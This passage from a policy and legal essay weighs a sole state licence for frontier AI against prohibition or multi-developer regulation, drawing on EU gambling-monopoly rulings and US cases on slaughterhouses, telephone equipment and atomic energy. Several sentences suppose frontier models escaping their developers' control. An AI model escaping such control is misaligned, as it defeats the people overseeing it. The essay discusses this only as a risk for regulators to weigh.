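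The usual reason for limiting frontier AI also weakens the case for a sole licence. Nobody knows how to build frontier AI safely, and that remains true whoever holds the licence. If experts can be sure that systems just above the limit are harmless, the state has no safety reason to forbid other developers to build them. If experts can't be sure, the licensee should not build them either. Guards and background checks might prevent the theft of a model, but they would not keep the model under its developer's control.

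Miotti thinks states could enforce a ban because the supply chain for AI chips is narrow. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Satellites can also detect the largest data centres. But better algorithms and smaller hardware might make monitoring impossible within a few years, so Miotti wants governments to act soon.

Supporters of prohibition disagree about how long it should last. More than 50,000 people endorsed an open letter in October 2025 that would lift a ban on superintelligence only after there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be safe and controllable. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* gives the text. Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have instead proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls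 for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

Amodei opposes even a pause. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, values the benefits it could bring, and believes that developers can build it safely. As thezvi notes, it is unclear from this whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause that included every country. Winter and Bullock add that powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, so forbidding it could also lead to deaths.

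### The case for a supervised exception

A conditional ban needs some way of meeting its conditions. Scientists will not reach a consensus on safety without evidence, and some of that evidence may come only from experiments on systems more capable than today's. One supervised facility could run these experiments in small steps and stop when a result surprised its inspectors. Miotti's fear that monitoring will become impossible strengthens this argument. A ban that is likely to fail eventually will leave people safer if somebody uses the time to learn how to control more capable systems.

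An opponent can reply that researchers do not understand existing models either and still have plenty to learn from them. The facility would also produce knowledge that others could steal, and governments might press it to build weapons or products. These objections are strongest while safety research on existing systems is making good progress. They weaken if researchers can identify a specific question that they could answer only with a more capable system. An exception on those grounds would cover specific experiments but not the right to sell frontier AI, so it would be much narrower than a commercial sole licence.

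### Too many developers or too dangerous a system

Whether a sole licence is necessary depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose the public will tolerate at most a 2% chance of catastrophe, and each developer has a chance p of causing one even under the best rules. If n developers have independent risks, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table shows how many developers, up to four, a state could license without exceeding 2%.

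| Risk from each developer | Total with one | Total with two | Total with four | Number the state could license |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.6% | Four |
| 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 3.6% | Two |
| 1.5% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 5.9% | One |
| 3% | 3.0% | 5.9% | 11.5% | None |

A sole licence is necessary here only when each developer's risk is between about 1% and 2%. Below 1%, the state could license at least two developers, which would preserve some competition and provide a replacement if one failed. Above 2%, the state should license none, as advocates of prohibition argue. The argument that the state should accept only the lowest possible risk does not support a sole licence, because forbidding everyone would be safer still on these assumptions.

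Racing strengthens the case for a single developer. If competition doubled each developer's risk from 0.4% to 0.8%, four developers would have a total risk of about 3.2%, while a developer without rivals would stay at 0.4%. The state would then have to ask whether approvals or a compulsory slowdown could remove the extra risk. Shared flaws weaken the case for a single developer. If all the developers' systems would fail together, four developers are no more dangerous than one, so there is no range of risk in which only a sole licence works. The state should then license either several developers or none.

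Nobody can measure these risks precisely enough to choose a row of the table. A state would have to judge mainly from how well rules for several developers worked in practice.

### Evidence that rules for several developers had failed

If a company ignored the White House accord, that would show only that voluntary commitments are weak. To show that binding rules had failed, a state would first have to give a regulator the staff, access and legal power to block training, and then use that power.

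The clearest sign of failure would be that developers kept skipping required precautions because a rival was close, even after heavy fines and licence suspensions. Another would be developers repeatedly hiding dangerous training runs from on-site evaluators. A third would be the regulator continuing to approve models that its own testers had failed, for fear of putting one company behind another. The state should try replacing the regulator's leaders and lengthening the compulsory waits before it closes any developer, because those remedies are less drastic.

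Serious accidents at several companies, each with a different cause, would suggest that there were too many projects. The state could then reduce the number of licences to two and see whether the accidents became rarer. But if every company followed the rules and their models still escaped control in the same way, the fault would probably lie in the methods they all used. A sole licensee would use those methods too, so the state would have better grounds for a ban.

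## The European legal test for an exclusive licence

European law would not necessarily require a state to try regulating several AI developers before licensing only one, though the state would have good reason to do so. The Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law for national courts, has let governments choose a single operator for a harmful activity without first testing rules for several, provided they show that they actually use the monopoly to reduce the harm.

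Most of the relevant cases are about gambling, which can ruin players and attract criminals. Several European states therefore gave one operator the exclusive right to run lotteries or take bets. Bookmakers in Malta, Gibraltar and Britain later began reaching customers in those states over the internet, and they sued when officials shut them out. The EU treaties let a business established in one member state provide services in another. An exclusive licence restricts that freedom, so the state has to justify it. The excluded bookmaker is in much the same position as an AI developer that meets every safety standard and still cannot get a licence.

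National courts establish the facts and decide these disputes. They send the Court questions about EU law, and its answers bind them. In many rulings, the Court therefore tells the national judges what to check.

### Aims and evidence

A state first has to name an aim in the public interest. The Court accepts protecting consumers, preventing fraud, discouraging people from squandering money on gambling, and keeping public order. Raising money is not enough. In *Zeturf Ltd v Premier ministre* (2011), a case about French horse betting, France said that a minor aim of its monopoly was to help the countryside by paying for horse breeding. The Court replied that economic grounds cannot justify restricting services, let alone a monopoly. The money for breeders could be a welcome side effect but not the reason for the monopoly. France also could not defend the monopoly by saying that several operators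 would be more work to supervise. If judges took the same approach to AI, the commercial rationale for a sole licence would probably fail at this first step.

The leading case on evidence is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Markus Stoß* (2010). Stoß had a shop in the German state of Hesse where customers could bet on sport with an Austrian bookmaker. Only Hesse could lawfully organise such bets there, and local officials ordered Stoß to stop. Stoß and several others in Hesse and Baden-Württemberg challenged the two states' monopolies. The German judges were troubled that nobody had studied the dangers of betting, or other ways of preventing them, before the states adopted their rules.

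The Court held that a government must give the judges all the evidence they need to be satisfied that a restriction is proportionate, but need not have carried out a study before passing the law. The government can therefore assemble its evidence when somebody sues.

### One controlled operator or several regulated ones

The judges in Hesse also asked whether the state could have licensed private bookmakers and policed their advertising and the kinds of bet they offered. The Court answered that a government may reasonably expect to control one operator better than several competing ones. A government that owns or closely supervises the operator can influence it in ways that go beyond ordinary regulation. For instance, French ministers had to approve the chief executive of the horse-betting monopoly.

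The necessity test is also easier to pass than it sounds, because each state decides how much protection it wants and need not match its neighbours. Suppose that licensing several bookmakers would prevent 80% of the harm from betting and a monopoly would prevent 90%. A state content with 80% could not justify the monopoly, but one that insisted on 90% could, because licensing several bookmakers would fall short of its target.

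The Court limits this freedom by allowing a monopoly only where the state wants a "particularly high level" of protection. The law must also ensure that the quantity and kind of games the operator offers serve that aim and are under strict public control. A government must not act as though it would accept less protection than it claims to want.

Competition can contribute to the harm. In *Sporting Exchange Ltd v Minister van Justitie* (2010), a Dutch court reasoned that a single licensee was easier to monitor and that competing licensees would make gambling addiction worse. The Court of Justice agreed that rival operators would compete to make their games more attractive, which would increase both spending and addiction. This is quite close to the claim that AI developers cut corners because they are racing each other. In both cases, regulating each competitor may not reduce the pressure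 they put on one another.

People could evade the German monopolies by using foreign websites, so the judges in Stuttgart doubted whether such monopolies were suitable. The Court rejected this objection. Illegal business on the internet is hard to police in many fields, and a state does not lose the right to make rules because some people will break them. A monopoly can therefore be lawful even if people can evade it, though it may achieve little.

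In the gambling judgments, the court gives little separate attention to whether a restriction's benefits outweigh its harms. *Stoß* requires national judges to check whether a restriction is suitable and whether it goes further than necessary, but not to weigh the added protection against everything the public loses. This omission matters less for betting than it would for AI, where the main objection to a monopoly is the power it gives its holder. A court that followed the gambling cases closely might have trouble taking that objection into account.

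### German betting and German slot machines

The consistency test has caused governments more trouble. In *Stoß*, the German judges found that the holders of the betting monopolies also ran lotteries, which they advertised heavily on posters and the internet, stressing that the profits paid for sport, culture and social work. Private companies could run casinos, slot machines and horse betting. The authorities were letting casinos and slot machines expand, even though these were more addictive than the sports betting that the states kept for themselves.

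The Court said that a state may keep a monopoly on one game and license private operators for another, because games vary in their stakes, their speed and the kind of people they attract. But if officials encourage people to play the more addictive games, a national court may conclude that the monopoly on the less addictive ones can no longer achieve its aim.

*Carmen Media Group Ltd v Land Schleswig-Holstein and Innenminister des Landes Schleswig-Holstein* (2010), decided on the same day, gives the details. Carmen Media, a bookmaker in Gibraltar, wanted to offer sports bets online in the northern German state of Schleswig-Holstein, which had its own monopoly. The company pointed out that other kinds of gambling were growing. The number of authorised casinos in Germany had risen from 66 to 81 between 2000 and 2006. The federal government had also relaxed its rules on slot machines, which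 the national court described as the most addictive form of gambling:

| Rule for slot machines | Before 2006 | From January 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines allowed in a café | 2 | 3 |
| Machines allowed in an arcade | 10 | 12 |
| Minimum floor space per machine in an arcade | 15 m² | 12 m² |
| Minimum length of a game | 12 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Maximum loss | €60 | €80 |

Together, the changes nearly tripled the number of games that an arcade of 150 square metres could offer each hour. Under the old rules, it could have ten machines, each playing up to 300 games an hour, for a total of 3,000. Under the new rules, it could have twelve machines, each playing up to 720 games an hour, for a total of 8,640. A government that expands the capacity of its slot-machine arcades this much will struggle to persuade a judge that it excludes private bookmakers because it fears addiction.

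Schleswig-Holstein replied that the different kinds of gambling were not comparable, so failings in one could not make the rules for another unlawful. The German court also asked whether it mattered that the federal government was partly responsible for the other games. The Court of Justice said it did not, because EU law binds Germany as a whole and its authorities must coordinate. In 2006, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had ruled against Bavaria's betting monopoly because it shut out private firms without any framework that would effectively reduce addiction. The states had responded with a new treaty aimed mainly at preventing addiction, which included restrictions on advertising. The German judges could still find the monopoly unjustified, even without a finding about advertising like the one in *Stoß*. A state can therefore lose its case because of what it does outside the monopoly,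 even if the licensee behaves well.

However, a state can expand legal gambling and still have a consistent policy. If many people gamble illegally, a legal operator may have to offer attractive games and advertise them to win those people over. The Court calls this controlled expansion. Its press release on a Dutch dispute involving the bookmaker Ladbrokes, *A Member State can prohibit the operation of games of chance* (2010), explains that national judges should ask whether illegal gambling is a problem and whether expanding legal gambling would solve it. If the state is encouraging a large expansion mainly to raise money, its policy is inconsistent.

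*Stoß* sets a similar limit on advertising. A monopolist may advertise enough to draw gamblers away from illegal operators, but it must not make gambling look harmless, dwell on big wins, or present betting as a way of supporting good causes. The exception for controlled expansion is sensible, but any monopolist that wants to grow can invoke it by claiming to be fighting the black market.

### The French horse-betting monopoly

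France controlled its horse-betting monopoly much more tightly, which made *Zeturf* a harder case. Pari Mutuel Urbain (PMU) had the sole right to take bets placed outside racecourses. In 2005 Zeturf, a Maltese company that took online bets on French races, asked the French agriculture minister to abolish that right. The minister never answered, which counted as a refusal under French law, and Zeturf went to court.

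The French government said it wanted to prevent fraud and money laundering and to protect people from the effects of gambling. It appeared to control PMU closely. Four of the ten board members represented the state, and ministers had to approve the chief executive and deputy. Officials also decided which kinds of bet PMU could offer, and inspectors could demand its documents and enter its premises.

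PMU nevertheless behaved like a company that wanted to grow. It advertised more and more, opened new betting outlets, introduced new kinds of bet and tried to attract people who had not bet before. Its website was one of the five largest commercial sites in France. The government defended this expansion as a way of keeping gamblers away from illegal operators. The European Commission objected that France had not shown that there was a black market in horse betting.

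PMU's non-profit status did not much reassure the Court. Public and charitable operators also want more income, and a good cause can make them want it more, because it is hard to give up money that pays for something worthwhile. The state as supervisor and PMU as operator were both supposed to restrain betting, but both stood to gain from it. PMU returned about 74% of the money staked to the bettors. About 12% went to the state and 8% to horse breeding, and most of the rest covered costs. An extra €100 million in bets would therefore have brought the state about €12 million and horse breeders about €8 million. The racing organisations that made up PMU could also increase betting by holding more races.

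The Court left the French judges to establish whether France had genuinely sought a particularly high level of protection, whether that level required a monopoly, and whether officials used their powers over PMU to pursue it rather than merely holding them. The judges also had to find that crime and addiction were real problems in France, that expanding legal betting could help to solve them, and that PMU advertised no more than this required.

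Zeturf alleged that criminals laundered large sums by trading in winning PMU betting slips, which they could do because PMU let people bet anonymously. The allegation bore directly on the aim of preventing fraud, and the Court told the French judges to find out whether it was true and, if so, whether tolerating the practice was compatible with a high level of protection. A licensee can therefore weaken the case for its monopoly by causing the harm that the monopoly is meant to prevent.

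### Choosing the licensee

Even if a state is allowed to license a single operator, it still has to choose which one. *Sporting Exchange* concerned the Netherlands, which granted one licence for each kind of game. De Lotto, a foundation, had held the licence for sports betting since 1961, and an American-owned company held the one for horse racing. Betfair, a British online betting exchange, applied for licences, and the justice minister refused in 2004. The Dutch authorities then renewed De Lotto's licence for five years and the other company's for three without inviting anyone else to apply.

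The Court accepted that the Netherlands could have a single operator and keep Betfair out of its market. But it held that the reasons for having one operator do not justify always choosing the same one. Competition between bookmakers may tempt customers to gamble more, but competition for a single licence does not have this effect, because only the winner will take bets. The state must publicise the opportunity, set objective criteria in advance and allow disappointed applicants to go to court, but it does not have to hold a formal tender. Under *Carmen Media*, similar requirements apply to systems that license several operators.

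The duty to let others compete for the licence has a wide exception. The state may award or renew the licence without competition if the licensee is a public body under direct state supervision or a private company under strict public control. Under *Stoß*, a monopoly is lawful only if it is strictly controlled, so most lawful monopolies might qualify for the exception. The duty would then protect competitors only when the state had already failed in its supervision. This would be a serious weakness in a field where the best developer can change within a few years.

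### A competitor with power over its rivals

The Court takes a stricter view when an operator can decide whether anyone else may enter its market. MOTOE, a Greek motorcycling association, wanted to organise races but never received the consent that Greek law required from ELPA, the national automobile club. ELPA organised races of its own and sold sponsorship for them. A scholarly commentary, *Case C-49/07, Motosykletistiki Omospondia Ellados NPID (MOTOE) v. Elliniko Dimosio*, describes the dispute and the ruling of July 2008.

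The case fell under competition law, which prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. A state breaks these rules if it grants an exclusive right that creates a risk of such abuse, even if no abuse is proven. ELPA did not need permission for its own races, and no law or review limited its power over other people's. The Court held that this gave ELPA an obvious advantage over its competitors. Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who advised the Court, accepted that there can be good reasons to refuse permission for a race, including safety, but the problem here was that a competitor made the decision and nobody checked it.

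In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union applied the same principle to football. FIFA and UEFA, which govern the sport and run its main competitions, required their approval for any new club competition, such as the proposed Super League. The Court held that the approval rules were unlawful because nothing ensured that they were transparent, objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate. EU Law Analysis (2024) notes that the principle covers gatekeepers in any field, whether the state gave them their power or they won it in the market. An AI licensee that helped write the standards for admitting a second developer would be in a similar position to ELPA.

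### Changing the rules later

A government might hesitate to relax a restriction for fear of seeming to admit that it was never necessary. The Court addressed this concern in Case C-440/23, decided on 16 April 2026. Between June 2019 and July 2021, a German customer lost money on online slot machines and lottery bets offered by two companies with Maltese licences, though Germany prohibited both products at the time. The customer sued to recover the money and transferred the claim to a company, which pursued it in Malta. Germany replaced its general ban with a system of prior approval in July 2021, and the Maltese court asked whether this change cast doubt on the earlier ban.

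The Court held that the reform did not in itself make the earlier ban inconsistent or invalid, as its press release *Online games of chance* (2026) explains. A state may start with a prohibition and then gradually move gamblers towards licensed operators. EU law also allowed the customer's contracts to be treated as void and the companies to be made to return the money. A company that ignores a ban, hoping the government will lift it, therefore takes a considerable risk.

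The companies also could not rely on Germany having allowed other online gambling, such as sports betting. The *Monthly case law digest April 2026* (2026), which the Court publishes, explains that sports betting appeals to fewer people, who can bet only as often as there are matches, while online casino games are available without limit and are especially likely to attract the young. Germany had banned the more dangerous games and allowed the less dangerous ones, which is the reverse of the pattern in *Carmen Media*.

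The 2026 case concerned a general ban, so it does not settle how the Court would treat a monopoly that a state later opened to competitors. But the Court's reasoning should apply fairly well to that situation. If it also applied to AI, a government could license a second developer when conditions improved without conceding that it should have done so from the start.

*Carmen Media* shows that a state can also phase in a restriction. When the German states banned gambling on the internet, they allowed lotteries to continue online for up to a year, mainly to help two companies that did almost all their business there and together employed 291 people. The Court thought that this short delay, with conditions to protect players, was unlikely to undermine the ban.

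### Whether the Court asks for enough evidence

These judgments can be criticised for demanding too little evidence. A government can create a monopoly without first studying the problem, choose its own level of protection, and argue that it expects to control one operator better than several. The Court did not tell Hesse to compare addiction under monopolies with addiction under licensed competition, although that comparison was central to the dispute. It also leaves the facts to national judges, who may differ in how closely they question their own governments.

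The claimants in *Stoß* tried to challenge the quality of the evidence by telling the Court that, according to press reports, a 2009 study of betting addiction commissioned by the German states had been manipulated. The Court refused to reopen the hearing, mainly because the study came after the German judges' questions.

The Court's approach has some merit. A state facing a new danger may need to act before anyone can finish a study, and the comparison that critics want may not exist. The consistency test adds another kind of evidence, because a government's conduct when money is at stake reveals a good deal about its real aims. *Zeturf* is also more demanding, since it requires a finding that crime and addiction are real problems in the country.

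But the consistency test mainly helps courts detect an insincere safety rationale. It is much less useful for judging whether a sincere one is correct. A government could run a strict monopoly in good faith and still prevent no more harm than it would by licensing several operators. Under the gambling cases, a court might well uphold that monopoly.

### How far the gambling cases reach

No court is known to have applied these rules to frontier AI, and they would not fit it perfectly. The Court gave governments wide discretion over gambling partly because Europeans have different moral, religious and cultural views about it, and partly because the EU had no common rules on it. Neither reason applies so clearly to AI. People of every culture would want to avoid a catastrophe, and the EU's 2024 AI Act set common rules for general-purpose AI models. A member state that wanted to ban all but one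 developer might therefore have less freedom than Hesse had with its bookmakers.

However, judges may defer more to a government that says rival developers endanger national security, especially if much of its evidence is secret. The weakness of the evidence requirement would then matter even more. The treaties expressly allow restrictions on grounds of public security, as *Sporting Exchange* notes, but the courts decided the gambling cases on the basis of consumer protection, fraud and addiction.

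The gambling judgments also rest mostly on the right to do business across borders within the EU. A developer with no establishment in a member state could not rely on the freedom to provide services as Betfair and Zeturf did. The three companies most often placed at the frontier are American, and if the US government gave one of them a sole licence, the other two would have to challenge it under American law.

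## American precedents: slaughterhouses, telephones and atomic energy

If the United States licensed only one AI developer, its competitors would have to turn to American law for help. The best-known American case on a monopoly granted for safety involved cattle slaughter in New Orleans. AT&T later defended its control of telephone equipment partly on safety grounds, and after the Second World War the federal government reserved atomic energy for itself. The slaughterhouse monopoly lasted about ten years, the government's monopoly over atomic power eight, and AT&T's ban on outside equipment more than half a century.

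### One slaughterhouse company for New Orleans

In March 1869 Louisiana passed a law to protect the health of New Orleans by moving its slaughterhouses. The law created a company with seventeen founders and gave it the sole right for 25 years to run the places where livestock came ashore and where butchers slaughtered it. The company's territory covered 1,154 square miles and had 200,000 to 300,000 inhabitants, and about 1,000 people worked in its meat trade. Every other slaughterhouse there had to close.

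The butchers kept their trade, however. The company had to build a slaughterhouse that could handle 500 animals a day, and had to admit any butcher who wanted to use it. The governor appointed an inspector, and the company owed a fine of $250 for refusing an animal the inspector had approved. The law fixed the charges. A butcher who kept ten cattle in the yard for two days paid the company $2 for the yard and $10 for the slaughterhouse, and paid the inspector $1. The company also kept the heads, feet, blood and entrails.

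Hundreds of lawsuits followed. In April 1873 the U.S. Supreme Court decided the three that remained, known as the *Slaughter-House Cases*, and upheld the law by five votes to four. Justice Samuel Miller wrote that a state's "police power", its general power to protect health and safety, lets it decide where slaughtering takes place. He thought the butchers could carry on their trade, because the company had to let them use its slaughterhouse at a fixed price. Legislatures had often granted exclusive privileges, and Miller believed nobody would have objected if the city itself had received this one. He also expected a company guarding its own privilege to enforce the rules better than ordinary officials would.

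The ruling established that Louisiana had the power to create the monopoly, but not that the monopoly made anyone safer. Miller conceded that the wisdom of the monopoly "may be open to question", and did not ask whether several inspected slaughterhouses would have kept the city just as healthy. The butchers had relied on the constitutional amendments that followed the Civil War. Miller thought they mainly protected formerly enslaved people and the rights of national citizenship, which did not include freedom from a state monopoly.

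Justice Stephen Field, dissenting, accepted that the state could move slaughtering below the city and have every animal inspected. He argued that these two measures achieved everything the law could do for health. If the company could safely slaughter cattle in a district of over a thousand square miles, he reasoned, other people could do so there under the same inspection. In one of the three lawsuits, for example, Louisiana's attorney general had sued to stop a group of butchers and stock dealers from buying land in that district for their own slaughterhouse.

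Field accepted some exclusive rights. He reasoned that the government has a duty to provide bridges and ferries, so it may offer exclusivity to whoever builds them, and that a patent covers something that would not exist without its inventor. But anyone could lawfully slaughter cattle in New Orleans before 1869. Field warned that the majority's reasoning would also permit a monopoly over baking bread, and would allow a monopoly to last a century instead of 25 years.

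Field was in effect applying the necessity test, and his argument is hard to answer. The law let the company open as many slaughterhouses as it liked, so the inspector might have had several to visit even under the monopoly. This weakens the possible defence that a monopoly makes inspection easier because one building is easier to inspect than ten.

The duty to admit every butcher also makes this a weak precedent for a sole licence. The closest equivalent in AI would be a single secure data centre where any developer could train a frontier model, after inspection and at a published price. The state would have one site to guard and could refuse a dangerous training run, while developers continued to compete. Under a sole licence, all other developers would have to stop training frontier models, as if Louisiana had allowed only one butcher to sell meat, so Miller's main reassurance, that the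 butchers could keep working, would not apply.

### The state takes back its promise

Louisiana's constitution of 1879 prohibited monopolies in slaughtering long before the 25 years were up, and New Orleans then opened the business to competitors. The original company sued one of them, the Butchers' Union company. It argued that its grant was a contract, and the federal Constitution forbids states to pass laws that impair contracts. The original company had spent heavily on buildings and yards in reliance on the state's promise.

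The company lost in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Butchers' Union Co. v. Crescent City Co.* (1884). Miller, again writing for the majority, agreed that the grant looked like a contract in every respect. But he held that a legislature cannot bargain away its power to protect public health or public morals, so a later legislature, or the people through a new constitution, could end the monopoly early. The Court relied on earlier cases in which states had banned lotteries and alcohol despite having chartered companies to supply them. It did not order Louisiana to pay compensation.

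In 1885, by contrast, the Court held that a state could not take away a gas company's exclusive right to lay pipes under the public streets. The company had received that right in return for supplying the city, and it had done its part. The state could still make rules to protect health and safety.

An exclusive licence granted purely for safety may therefore be easier to revoke than one granted to attract investment. The promises to investors that Bostrom recommends for a private AI monopoly would make its licence more like the gas company's. The constitutional ban on impairing contracts applies only to the states, so it would not stop Congress from revoking a federal AI licence. However, a licensee that had been promised a fixed term could still sue for compensation.

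Louisiana also had a replacement available, because Butchers' Union was ready to build as soon as the law allowed it. A state that revoked a sole AI licence after ten years might find no other company ready to replace the developer.

### How American courts review economic restrictions now

American courts today rarely strike down economic laws. Under the usual standard, called rational basis review, a law survives if a judge can think of a legitimate aim it might plausibly serve. The government need not produce evidence, and the aim need not be the one legislators had in mind. European judges in the gambling cases, by contrast, require the state to produce evidence and act consistently. An Act of Congress creating a sole licence would probably pass the American test, because preventing a catastrophe is a legitimate aim and a legislator could reasonably think one developer is easier to control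 than several.

Appeals courts disagree about whether a state may pass a law solely to protect some businesses from others. In 2004 the Tenth Circuit upheld an Oklahoma law that allowed only licensed funeral directors to sell caskets in the state. It held that protecting a local industry is a legitimate aim in itself, and the Second Circuit later agreed. The Fifth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits have held that such protection is not a legitimate aim in itself.

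In the Fifth Circuit's 2013 case, Louisiana officials had stopped a group of monks from selling the wooden caskets they made. The state said it was protecting consumers and public health, but it did not require a casket for burial and set no standards for making one. The judges concluded that the rule did nothing except protect funeral directors, and struck it down. Their reasoning resembles the European consistency test, but an American court is likely to strike down a rule on these grounds only when the safety argument makes almost no sense, and few judges would say that about frontier AI.

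Judges examine the decisions of government agencies more closely than those of legislatures. *The Myth of Hush-A-Phone v. United States* (Tran, 2019) explains that a court can overturn an agency's decision if it is arbitrary or lacks substantial evidence. If Congress let an agency decide whether to exclude other AI developers, the agency would need to give reasons and support them with findings. AT&T and the Federal Communications Commission failed to do this in *Hush-A-Phone*, a dispute over a plastic cup that attached to a telephone mouthpiece.

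### AT&T and the plastic cup

AT&T's Bell System ran most of the American telephone network, and for decades its tariffs, the terms of service it filed with regulators, prohibited customers from attaching any device that the telephone company had not supplied. Tran traces the rule to private contracts of 1899 and tariffs of 1913. AT&T argued that outside equipment could harm the service. But a Bell company, Western Electric, made almost all the approved equipment, so the ban also gave AT&T a monopoly over telephones, which were not a natural monopoly even if the network was.

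The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone's mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear the speaker. In early 1950 about 40,000 were in use, compared with more than 35 million Bell telephones. Telephone companies nevertheless told customers to remove the cup or risk losing their service. Tran points out that the cup's maker began the legal dispute in December 1948 by asking the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to declare the ban unlawful, although many accounts say that AT&T sued the maker.

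The FCC took seven years to reach a final decision. It found that the cup did not physically damage the network. It also dismissed as "largely conjectural" AT&T's claim that a clumsy attachment would leave more telephones off the hook. But when a caller pressed the cup to their face for privacy, the person at the other end heard a quieter, slightly distorted voice. The FCC counted this as harm to the telephone system and upheld the ban.

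In *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America* (1956), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned that decision. The cup affected only the two people on the call, and the FCC had not found that it harmed anyone else. A caller could produce much the same sound by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece. The judges held that customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". The FCC had also disregarded one of the cup's advantages, a quieter line, because AT&T sold switches for the same purpose, which the judges called a poor reason.

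The D.C. Circuit also noticed how much AT&T gained from delay, since it could sell its own equipment until the FCC told it to stop, while competitors needed the FCC's permission to start. A sole AI licensee would have the same advantage, because every month a regulator spent considering a second developer would extend the licensee's monopoly by a month.

In 1957 the FCC ordered AT&T to allow devices that did no harm, but AT&T changed its rules as little as it could. According to Tran, it still banned any electrical connection to its lines and accepted other devices only with proof that they were harmless. In 1959 the Texas inventor Thomas Carter began selling the Carterfone, which linked a telephone to a two-way radio when the user placed the handset in a cradle. Carter had sold about 3,500 by the end of 1966, although telephone companies warned customers not to use them.

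AT&T defended its rules more broadly by arguing that it needed complete control over every part of the network because it was responsible for the whole. It said that if several companies supplied equipment, nobody would be fully responsible when something failed, and outside manufacturers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. Some supporters of a sole AI licence similarly argue that one organisation would be easier to hold responsible than five.

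The FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) rejected AT&T's argument, finding that the Carterfone did not harm the network and that AT&T had not shown it needed to ban harmless devices to do its job. The FCC's main objection was that the ban covered harmless and harmful devices alike. Telephone companies could still exclude harmful equipment and set reasonable standards for the rest, which the FCC thought would fully protect the network. If the companies improved the network, they could revise the standards, and manufacturers would have to adapt their devices.

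### Technical standards replace the ban

AT&T's next set of rules let customers attach their own equipment, but only through a connecting device that the telephone company supplied. Critics told the FCC that AT&T was still assuming, without proof, that outside equipment was harmful, but the FCC let the rules take effect.

In April 1973 state regulators who had studied 1,523 cases of trouble with customers' own equipment announced that it had made telephone service worse. According to the website History of Computer Communications, they had to get their data from AT&T, which hoped to reverse the Carterfone decision. Some of the faults were no doubt genuine, but a count of faults in customers' equipment does not show whether it failed more often than AT&T's.

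*North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (Fourth Circuit, 1977) describes the registration system that the FCC set up in orders of 1975 and 1976. A manufacturer registered each model by showing that it met technical standards, and customers could then plug it directly into the network. The telephone companies' own equipment had to meet the same standards. Telephone companies and state regulators challenged the system in court and lost. By then, more than 25 years had passed since the maker of the Hush-A-Phone first complained.

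The FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Part 68* (2000) lists the four harms that the standards were meant to prevent:

- electric shocks and similar dangers to telephone workers
- damage to the telephone company's equipment
- faults in its billing equipment
- worse service for anyone other than the people on the call

The standards did not cover product quality, which the FCC left to customers and consumer law. Prices fell, and new products such as computer modems reached the market. In the 1970s hardly anyone outside the telephone companies understood how equipment affected the network, so the FCC based its first standards largely on the companies' own. By 2000 independent laboratories and standards bodies had developed, and the FCC proposed to let private bodies do most of the work. Outside expertise grew after the market opened, whereas a sole licence for AI would probably keep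 most expertise inside the licensee.

Standards worked for telephones because engineers knew what harm to look for. They could test a modem on a bench, and if a bad one passed, the telephone company could disconnect it. Nobody has an equally reliable test for whether a frontier model will escape its developer's control. The telephone cases are good evidence that a regulator should require an incumbent to prove harm, but much weaker evidence that standards alone would make several AI developers safe.

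### The government's atomic monopoly

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a closer precedent for a sole licence. It moved the Army's wartime bomb programme to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. *Nuclear Power*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, describes the core of the technology under the Act as a government monopoly.

The commission owned all the fissionable material in the country, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, and had to compensate anyone who already held some. It also owned every plant that could produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Private companies could run these plants under contract, but they had to accept frequent inspections and could not subcontract the work without permission. The President decided each year how much fissionable material the commission's plants should produce.

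Congress limited the monopoly so that independent research could continue. The commission had to give researchers as much material as was practical, but never enough for any one of them to build a bomb. Anyone who broke the safety rules had to return the material. The commission could also allow private ownership of small research plants. Uranium ore, which is much less dangerous, remained privately owned, though most transfers needed a licence.

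The Act controlled information more tightly. It created a category called "restricted data", which covered the design of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material and its use to generate power. Such information was secret from the moment somebody discovered it, even in a private laboratory, unless the commission decided that publication was safe. The MAGIC paper proposes similar secrecy for AI. Such secrecy makes theft harder, but it also prevents outside scientists from checking whether the monopolist's work is safe.

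Congress did not expect the 1946 arrangement to be permanent. It acknowledged in the first section of the Act that nobody could yet tell how civilian atomic energy would affect society, and that "any legislation will necessarily be subject to revision". A law on AI, whose effects are also uncertain, could sensibly begin with a similar acknowledgement.

### Licences for private reactors

Congress revised the Atomic Energy Act in 1954. By then the Soviet Union and Britain had tested atomic bombs, so the government's monopoly was no longer keeping the basic technology from other countries. American companies wanted to build nuclear power stations, but they could not own reactors or see much of the research they needed. President Eisenhower had asked Congress to let them invest and to allow more cooperation with allies.

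*Public Law 703* (1954), the new Atomic Energy Act, introduced commercial licences and antitrust provisions. The U.S. Code (2015) still requires the regulator to issue these licences "on a nonexclusive basis" to applicants who meet its safety standards, among other conditions. The United States therefore uses ordinary licensing for a technology that can cause a very serious accident. The government kept ownership of the fissionable material for another ten years, but licensed companies can now own it too, under the U.S. Code's *Domestic distribution of special nuclear material*.

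Nuclear weapons remained a government monopoly. Congress could separate nuclear power from weapons because a power station and a bomb need different material. Fuel for most power reactors contains less than 5% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while a typical uranium bomb needs about 90%. A legislature would find it much harder to separate the safe uses of frontier AI from the dangerous ones, since a model that can repair a flaw in software can often also exploit it.

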